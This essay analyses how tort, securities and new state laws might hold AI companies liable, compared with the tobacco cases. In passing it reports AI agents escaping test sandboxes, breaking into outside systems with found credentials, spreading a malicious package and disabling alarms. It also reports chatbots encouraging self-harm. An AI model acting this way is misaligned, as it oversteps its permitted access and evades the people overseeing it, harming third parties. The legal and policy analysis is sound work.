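The jury never had to decide what Brockman meant, because on 18 May it found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer promised to appeal. The papers stay public regardless of any appeal, and The Verge (2026) keeps a running list of the exhibits.

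OpenAI's files may still contain something worse. The lawsuit was about a charity, and lawyers usually get only the documents relevant to their claims. SecurityWeek reports that the judge warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." In a lawsuit over an accident, lawyers would ask for different documents, such as test results and managers' messages about them. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

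The most damaging note about motive would show an executive accepting a serious chance of mass death for money or to win. No such note has come out. The private papers published so far suggest that the founders worried about AI and also wanted to control it, which is roughly what they have accused one another of in public.

### Contradiction and accepted danger

A hidden fact is more likely to hurt a company if it contradicts something the company has told people, as the tobacco memos did, or if it shows that someone decided to expose other people to a danger. A researcher's private pessimism does neither if the company is already as pessimistic in public.

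Of the cases documented so far, the computing pledge comes closest to passing both. OpenAI had publicly promised the resources, and managers who knew the team's purpose chose to use them elsewhere. But they were deciding on a budget, and they may have thought that testing current models did more for safety than research on future ones. The missed alarms in June and July did more visible harm, but the staff involved may not have realized what they were accepting.

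The second column of the table lists what has been documented, at least by sworn testimony or several sources, and the third lists what is only possible. The last two columns apply the tests to each kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | Documented | Only possible | Would it contradict the company? | Would it show a decision to accept danger for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of probability and timing | One Anthropic team leader's own figure, above 10% in a decade | An official figure for a particular model | Only if the company had implied a lower risk or a later date | Yes, if managers approved a release knowing it |
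| Unreleased models | An internal OpenAI prototype led the Hugging Face attack | Testing without the safeguards that company policy required | Yes, if the company broke its published policy | Yes, if managers knew the safeguards were missing |
| Incidents and delays | OpenAI staff saw escapes in May, and the public heard in August | Other break-ins that companies never reported | Yes, if the company had called its tests secure | Only if staff understood the danger and carried on |
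| Safety checks | Murati's sworn account of Altman's false statement about a review | A release after a clear and serious test failure | Yes, if the company said it had followed its process | Yes, more plainly than any other kind |
| Safety resources | OpenAI's safety team got far less than 20% of its compute | Similar shortfalls at other companies | Yes, where there was a public pledge | Partly, since managers put other work first |
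| Dissent and silence | Exit agreements that threatened employees' shares | Specific warnings that managers buried | Yes, if the company claimed to welcome criticism | Only if managers rejected a warning about danger |
| Motives | Brockman's 2017 note about the non-profit | A note accepting mass death as a price of winning | Yes, if the company had given another reason | Yes, if the note was about danger and not about money alone |

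## Does the law need a lie?

Most of the claims that an injured person can bring against a company in an American court don't require proof that it lied or hid anything. Fraud does, and so does racketeering based on fraud, which is how the government won its 2006 judgment against the tobacco companies. The other claims depend on how dangerous the product was, how careful the company was and what it knew. An open admission is often the best evidence of what it knew. The rules vary from state to state, but in outline they work like this:

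| Claim | Must the company have misled anyone? | Effect of an open admission of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, or racketeering based on fraud | Yes | Helps the company, except on details it misstated |
| Failure to warn | No, but its warning must have been inadequate | Helps against users if the warning was specific enough |
| Negligence | No | Mostly hurts, because it shows that the company foresaw harm |
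| Abnormally dangerous activity | No | Hurts, because it suggests that care can't remove the danger |
| Punitive damages | No | Hurts, unless the company acted on what it knew |

### Fraud and the cigarette label

To win a fraud case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, meant people to rely on it, and harmed someone who did. A half-truth can count as misleading. Under the federal racketeering law, the government doesn't have to show that any customers believed the lie, but it still has to prove a scheme to deceive.

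An executive who has said for years that AI could kill everyone is hard to sue for denying the danger. But his warnings don't protect him if he misstates something narrower. If his company told customers that its test environment was sealed while its engineers were watching agents get out, it would have misled those customers, whatever it had said about extinction. Vague assurances are harder to sue over, because courts tend to treat a phrase like "safety is our priority" as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on.

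Lies mattered so much in the tobacco lawsuits partly because Congress has required warning labels on cigarette packs since the 1960s. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the labelling law prevented smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in advertisements after 1969. They could still sue for fraud, so their lawyers had a strong reason to look for lies. Congress has passed no such law for AI, and people suing AI companies have more claims to choose from.

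### Negligence, dynamite and the Ford Pinto

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and causes a kind of harm it could have foreseen. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should have taken a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

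Suppose another month of testing would cost an AI company $50 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The testing would save $100 million on average, so skipping it would be negligent. Few juries do this calculation, but a company that has called catastrophe a serious possibility can't easily argue that the probability of one was too small to consider. It would do better to argue that it took every sensible precaution.

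A company has to pay for the harm it causes through a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, however careful it was. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, reserves this rule for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply it to some advanced AI. Jakub Pachocki's statement that no lab has sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring would help a plaintiff show that the danger remains despite reasonable care. Showing that the activity is uncommon is harder, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, although very few companies train frontier models. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the rule much beyond hazards such as explosives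 and toxic chemicals.

Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, usually one who knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at fairly low speeds, and the company could have made it safer for a few dollars a car. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, which an appeal court upheld in 1981. Ford had not publicized the test results, but the jury could punish it for selling the car despite knowing them, without finding that it had lied.

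An AI executive's warning helps prove that he knew of a danger, but the plaintiff still has to show that he disregarded it. A company that tested for the danger and delayed a launch because of the results would have a good defense. If its files showed that managers had approved a release despite a failed test, the executive's earlier warning would strengthen the plaintiff's case.

None of these claims deals well with extinction. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop before harm occurs, but they rarely award damages for a risk alone, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil suggests adding punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. Insurance doesn't solve the problem either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic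 has told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

### The common-knowledge defence

A seller generally doesn't have to warn people about a danger they already know, such as the sharpness of a knife. Tobacco companies developed this rule into the common-knowledge defence, the argument that the public had always known smoking was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected a version of this defence in the racketeering case, but it has often succeeded against individual smokers.

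To support the defence, the companies hired historians to testify about old newspapers, magazines and school textbooks that had warned against cigarettes. Louis Kyriakoudes, a historian who has testified for smokers, reviewed this evidence in *Historians' testimony on "common knowledge" of the risks of tobacco use* (2006). He found that the companies' historians drew on research that the industry's lawyers had collected and left out the industry's own records, so the tobacco companies hardly appeared in their history of smoking. Robert Proctor, another historian who testifies against the industry, pointed out the same year that its experts were making two arguments that were hard to reconcile. They told juries that ordinary people had always known smoking was harmful, but also that doctors had honestly doubted it well after the 1950s.

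Newspaper warnings show what people could have read, but not what they believed. In 1954, around nine in ten Americans told Gallup they had heard smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten thought it did. The tobacco companies were publishing their denials in the same newspapers.

The defence survived Philip Morris's 1999 admission. For *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* (2020), Stephan Risi and Robert Proctor used software to compare 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016, looking for words that one side used much more than the other. The companies' lawyers talked about the smoker's "decisions" and about friends and relatives who had told him to quit. They rarely said "personal responsibility", and they avoided words such as "profits" and "customer". The study shows that these lawyers tried to keep attention on what the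 smoker knew, but it doesn't measure whether this persuaded juries.

Courts have disagreed about how much common knowledge covers. In *American Tobacco v. Grinnell* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that the general health risks of smoking were common knowledge by 1952, when the smoker in the case started, so the company had no duty to warn him of them. It held that the risk of addiction was not common knowledge then. South Korea's Supreme Court was more favorable to the industry, finding that decades of news reports had made the dangers widely known and that the companies' warnings were therefore not defective. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on the Korean decision, objects that many smokers start as children, when they may not fully understand the danger, and that addiction then limits their freedom to act on what they learn.

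An AI company would have a fairer claim to this defence than the tobacco companies had, because it helped to spread the warnings. Its lawyers could show a jury the 2023 extinction statement and years of interviews. But if courts follow the Texas approach, those warnings would cover only the general danger. Someone can have heard that AI might end the world without knowing that a particular agent has learned to switch off its own monitoring.

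Under the more recent version of the *Restatement*, a company that could reasonably have made its product safer also generally can't escape liability by warning people about the danger.

### People who never accepted the risk

A warning protects a company mainly because it gives the person who hears it a choice. A smoker who reads the label can put the packet back. A business that reads about an AI agent's failures can decide not to buy the agent, or keep it away from anything important. If the business goes ahead anyway, the AI company can argue that the business accepted the risk, and may also have a contract that limits what the business can claim.

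Bystanders haven't signed the contract, and they often can't avoid the danger even if they know about it. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that crashed into another one, the California Supreme Court thought that bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the product. Tobacco companies also faced claims from bystanders. Non-smoking flight attendants sued them in 1991 over second-hand smoke in cabins, and the companies could hardly argue that the attendants had chosen to smoke. The companies settled in 1997 by agreeing to pay $300 million for medical research.

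Nearly everyone at risk of extinction from AI is a bystander. Even a person who has watched every interview with Sam Altman and believes all of it can't avoid the risk by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. In law, accepting a risk has to be voluntary, and it usually isn't if the defendant's wrongdoing has left the person with no reasonable alternative. An executive's warning is therefore a weaker defence when it describes a risk that nobody can opt out of.

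### One warning, used by both sides

Imagine that a town's water company licenses an AI agent to run its treatment plant. To meet a cost target, the agent disables an alarm and adds too much of a chemical. Three residents die. Two years earlier, the AI company's chief executive had said on television, "This technology could kill everyone, and we might lose control of our own models." The families and the water company both sue.

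The families' lawyers want the jury to see the interview. The hearsay rule doesn't bar it, because a party can use an opponent's statements against them. The lawyers argue that the chief executive foresaw a loss of control and sold the agent anyway. The AI company replies that he was talking about future superintelligence, not water treatment, and that talk of extinction would frighten the jury. This objection might succeed, because a judge can exclude evidence if its power to prejudice a jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The families would have a better chance with the second half of his sentence than with the first.

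The AI company wants to use the interview in its defense against the water company. It usually can't introduce its own executive's words to prove that they were true, since that would be hearsay. But it can introduce them to show that the water company had heard a warning, and argue that it knew AI agents could go wrong and should have kept a person in charge of the chemicals. The water company answers that "could kill everyone" gave it no idea what to guard against.

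Both sides make arguments that are in tension. The families say the warning was specific enough to show what the AI company knew, while the water company says it was too vague to be useful. The AI company has to argue that the warning was too vague to show what it knew but specific enough to be useful. The judge could accept both of the plaintiffs' arguments, because a defendant can foresee a general type of accident without telling its customers how to prevent one.

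Then discovery produces a test report. Three weeks before the launch, the agent had disabled an alarm in a simulated factory, and a manager had written "ship it, we'll patch later". The report doesn't contradict anything the chief executive said on television, but it shows that the company knew about the specific danger, told nobody and went ahead. That helps the plaintiffs' claims for negligence, failure to warn and punitive damages. The interview would also make it hard for the manager to say that he hadn't realized such failures could be serious.

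### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors get more protection from misleading statements than the public does. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

A company's list of risk factors can be a half-truth if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 1996 a New York judge compared this to warning a hiker that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon was one foot away. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook because it had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court took the case but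 dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Some other courts have been more willing to assume that investors read risk factors as statements about the future.

Anthropic faced this problem when it filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risk factors. The filing warned of "a risk" that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". On its own, that warning would look a little like Facebook's, because Anthropic's models had already broken into other organizations' systems.

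But Anthropic disclosed that too. It told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). By writing "have been" and "again", Anthropic avoided the half-truth of presenting something that had already happened as only a possibility.

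Anthropic wrote that misbehaviour by models it uses internally "could" lead them to operate outside its intended controls. After the April incident with its internal Mythos model, this was arguably no longer just a possibility. An investor would still struggle to win a case over that wording, because the incident was public. Being open about accidents protects a company well in this kind of lawsuit, since investors can't easily claim that a widely reported fact surprised them.

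The warning about existential risk in Anthropic's filing begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", without naming who raised them. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot". This is a fair criticism of the company's candour, but it would probably not make a good legal claim, because Amodei's estimate was already public.

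Investors are also the wrong people to protect if the worry is extinction. Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) points out how little Anthropic wrote about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

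### Laws about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the closest thing in American law to a ban on tobacco-style denial by AI companies. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, seeking up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

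The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so this law does come close to requiring a lie. It could apply to a company that called a risk "very low" in public while its managers privately treated it as one in fifty, but it would not apply to a company that admitted the risk was high and kept building.

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model before releasing it, but it doesn't set a safety standard they must meet. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they handle risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. An attorney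 general or court that later obtains the full text could check whether the redactions were justified.

SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to write vague promises, because the state can punish a company for misdescribing its framework but not for having a weak one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

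Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The National Law Review also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

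The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, and SB 53 didn't cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

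New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

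The European Union relies more on confidential reporting, so the regulator sees much more than the public does. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets makers of the most powerful general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on large-scale risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model and must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

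The three systems treat whistleblowers differently:

- **California** protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the main protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments had narrowed it.
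- **New York** added no special protection in the RAISE Act, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.
- **The EU** extended its general whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter also promised not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the AI Office.

An engineer in California who came across a problem outside his own job might therefore have to rely on older state law, which mainly protects people who report that an employer has broken a rule. That law would be little help if the problem were dangerous but legal.

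By late 2026 these laws had produced published frameworks and model reports, but little news. California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will combine all the companies' reports anonymously. The most revealing documents about AI accidents and internal decisions had come from OpenAI's own investigation, Musk's lawsuit and Anthropic's share offering. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is how hard the attorney general looks for false statements, since no one else can enforce the rule against them.

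### Florida uses Altman's words against him

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally in state court. The case is about harm ChatGPT has allegedly already done, including encouraging suicide, advising killers and making teenagers dependent on it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, of which only two, deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, are mainly about false or misleading statements. The others include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

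Florida uses Altman's extinction warnings in three places. It first quotes his 2015 blog post to show that he recognized the danger while recruiting scientists with talk of a better world. Then, under a heading accusing OpenAI and Altman of knowing ChatGPT's dangers and ignoring them, it quotes his remark from the same year about the end of the world and "great companies". It also cites the guns, gold and gas masks he said he had stored in case AI attacked, and contrasts his preparations for himself with his alleged neglect of Floridians. Finally, in the defective design count, it argues that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and lists among the dangers "according to them—the extinction of humanity".

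These quotations are weak evidence about a chatbot, because a person can fear superhuman machines without knowing that ChatGPT would help a teenager plan his suicide. Florida has a better admission from OpenAI, which stated in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it received unsafe input. That admission describes the product and one of the harms in the case.

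Florida's fraud count concerns OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and doesn't mention extinction. The state also accuses OpenAI of making no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. Altman's warnings about extinction don't contradict that accusation, because a parent who heard them would have learned nothing about self-harm, violence, addiction or mental decline, which are the dangers the failure-to-warn count covers.

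The gross negligence count depends more on conduct. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It argues that this showed "conscious disregard" for people's safety, and reserves the right to ask for punitive damages. If it can prove the allegation, Altman's public warnings would make it harder for him to say that he hadn't taken the risks seriously. Florida also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, which treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data on children under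 13 without their parents' consent.

Much of the complaint comes from earlier disclosures. Florida quotes Greg Brockman's diary, including his question "Financially what will take me to $1B?", and testimony that became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk lost that case, but Florida is now using evidence from it.

Discovery in Florida's case could produce more evidence. Each side can ask for documents that are relevant to the claims and proportionate to what is at stake. The state can clearly ask how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, who shortened the testing, what staff knew about the model's tendency to flatter users, and why the company didn't check users' ages. It can also argue for asking about extinction, because its complaint cites Altman's warnings and the safety team that never got the computing power it was promised. OpenAI can reply that private forecasts about superintelligence have nothing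 to do with a teenager's conversations in 2025, and a judge may well agree.

Some evidence would be unavailable even with a sympathetic judge. OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice and has no reason to hand over tests of unreleased models that played no part in the alleged harm. It also can't provide a record of judgements that nobody wrote down. Anthropic and Google aren't defendants, so their files would mostly stay private.

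The public may also not see the documents that Florida's lawyers obtain. Companies often hand over sensitive documents on condition that they stay confidential, and a settlement before trial can keep them that way. Minnesota avoided this in its 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, which required them to open millions of pages of documents to the public. Florida could ask the same of OpenAI.

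## What happened when an insider repeated what was already public?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the public that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone. Their employers had been saying so for years. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his post on X had more than 150 million views within two days. This was close to a real test of the argument from admission. If a warning loses its force once companies have admitted the danger, few people should have paid attention to his.

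### What Coxon wrote

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

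He was less critical of Anthropic in interviews than in his post. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told *WIRED* Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't think it was cutting corners. He also said that today's AI does not threaten civilization. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. The post and the interviews are consistent if he meant that the race was irresponsible and that Anthropic was competing more carefully than OpenAI.

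Coxon gave up some money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees' shares don't start to vest until six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value.

Three colleagues still at Anthropic then backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in this exchange, wrote, "Jacob is correct here". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams and said he was speaking only for himself, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic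 insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

If Marks is right, the people with the most power to slow the work down are also the most worried about it, and they can't claim ignorance. Outsiders can't check his remark, and he may mostly know senior people in research.

### Critics asked for receipts

Several journalists pointed out that Coxon had disclosed nothing new. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck News* said that he was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed no non-public information about them. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific, correctable negligence, and she expected "terrible policy" to follow. Forlini noted that he had shared no emails or screenshots and had named no project to shut down and no manager who had ignored a warning. But she thought his vagueness might have made it easier for other researchers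 to speak without having to prove everything they said.

The critics are right that Coxon provided no documents, but he did add two things to what the companies had already admitted. He alleged that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they told the press, though he gave no example. He also resigned, at some personal sacrifice, which could show people who had taken the executives' warnings for advertising that at least one insider was sincere. The case is therefore not quite a pure test of what happens when someone repeats a known fact.

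Anthropic published much more specific information the next day. In an assessment of four break-ins by its models, the earliest from January, it described how one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and how the package ended up on 15 outside systems. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had seemed to think they were in a simulation, admitting that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". This correction of its own reassurance is closer to the tobacco disclosures than anything Coxon wrote. Gonzales reported the correction partway through an article about Coxon's resignation.

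### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg compares Coxon with two better-known people who had left AI companies with similar warnings and reached far fewer readers. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post had roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's.

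A view is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for several. Huamani reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the true number was probably lower. The same inflation affects all three counts, however, and they differ enormously.

Coxon's plainer writing may be part of the explanation. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but Leike's best-known line was about a company's priorities, while Coxon's was about everyone dying within a few years. Gizmodo mocked Sharma for expressing deep concern about "something".

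Lichtenberg gives most weight to timing, especially anger over data centres. Several polling organizations date the shift to majority opposition to February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies may have been readier to believe the worst of them. But people can object to higher electricity bills without caring about superintelligence, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning.

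That summer's accidents fit the timing better, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after both earlier resignations. Forlini thinks the attack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. But public nervousness can't be the whole explanation. Jakub Pachocki, who was far more senior than Coxon, published a much more specific essay two days before Coxon's post, when people were just as nervous. His essay evidently didn't reach the mainstream, since Forlini considers Coxon's message the first AI warning to truly do so.

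The replies from current staff also set Coxon apart. An employer can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, but it can't easily dismiss the person who runs its alignment research that way. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, the critic of "doom trolling", wrote that these replies shocked him more than the resignation. The replies may have kept the story going and made politicians take it seriously. They are less likely to have started it, because the post was already spreading widely on the first night, and accounts differ on whether Hubinger replied that night or the next day.

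Finally, Coxon may have been lucky. In an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided some of them into eight separate groups and showed each person how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but otherwise a song's success depended heavily on early downloads, which were partly accidental. Posts on X spread in a similar way. The summer's events probably made it likely that some warning would take off, without determining which one.

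### How publicity works without news

Several scholars have argued that making a known fact public can change what people do. Coxon's critics assumed instead that a warning has to contain new information to do any good.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Suk-Young Chwe wrote about what game theorists call common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Tobacco companies used the same phrase in court to mean only that each smoker had heard of the danger. The difference matters when people will act only if others do. Suppose each of ten senators would vote to slow AI down if at least five of the others would too. If each reads a persuasive report alone, none of them acts, because none knows what the others have read. If someone then reads the report aloud in the chamber, the senators learn nothing new about AI, but all ten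 can act because each knows the others have heard it.

Chwe drew some of his evidence from advertising. He found that companies selling products people prefer to buy when others do too, such as computers, paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. A Super Bowl viewer knows that many other people are watching. A viral post on X works in much the same way, because X shows its view count. A friend who covers arts and culture messaged Forlini about the "impending AI apocalypse" in a group chat of reporters who don't write about technology.

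In *The Elephant in the Room* (2006), the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel argued that keeping an open secret, which people know about but avoid mentioning, needs everyone's cooperation, and that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next to speak. Once somebody does, the others can no longer pretend not to know. The danger of AI doesn't fit this description very well, because Sam Altman had been talking about the end of the world since 2015. The open secret might have been narrower, that the staff were frightened by their own work. Three colleagues spoke up almost as soon as Coxon had, as Zerubavel would predict, although Hubinger and Marks may have been willing to say the same thing earlier if asked.

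Ari Adut, also a sociologist, argued in *On Scandal* (2008) that publicity about a wrong does damage of its own. His best-known case is Oscar Wilde. Many people in London knew or suspected that Wilde had sex with men, which was a crime, but the authorities left him alone. In 1895 Wilde sued his lover's father for libel, and newspapers reported the evidence from the trial. Officials could no longer ignore it without seeming to condone it, so they prosecuted him, and he went to prison for two years. On this theory, Coxon's post mattered less because it informed legislators than because reporters would now ask them what they intended to do. But Wilde had broken a specific law. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, so there was no comparable offence to punish.

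The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein are more suspicious of publicity. In 1999 they described availability cascades, in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, so repetition makes it seem more likely. They also take other people's alarm as evidence, while doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. One example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where Kuran and Sunstein thought the public was far more afraid than the evidence of harm justified. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of people who saw Coxon's post is therefore no evidence about whether he was right.

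These theories predict different effects. If Coxon set off an availability cascade, people should have become more afraid of AI. If he created shared awareness or something like a scandal, public opinion could have stayed the same while politicians began to behave differently.

### Fear of extinction

The longest series of polls asks people how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November 2023 the figure was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). In late 2024 it was 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, in a survey that used almost the same words (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). Concern about extinction fell during the period when Altman had stopped talking about it.

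By September 2026 concern had risen again, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. A viral post that frightened people regardless of their politics should have affected both groups. President Trump's dismissal of the danger may have kept concern among conservatives from rising. But a comparison across three years can't show what happened in one week.

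The question also doesn't distinguish people who think extinction is likely from those who are concerned only because it would be so bad. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that asked about likelihood. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Over nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off that list.

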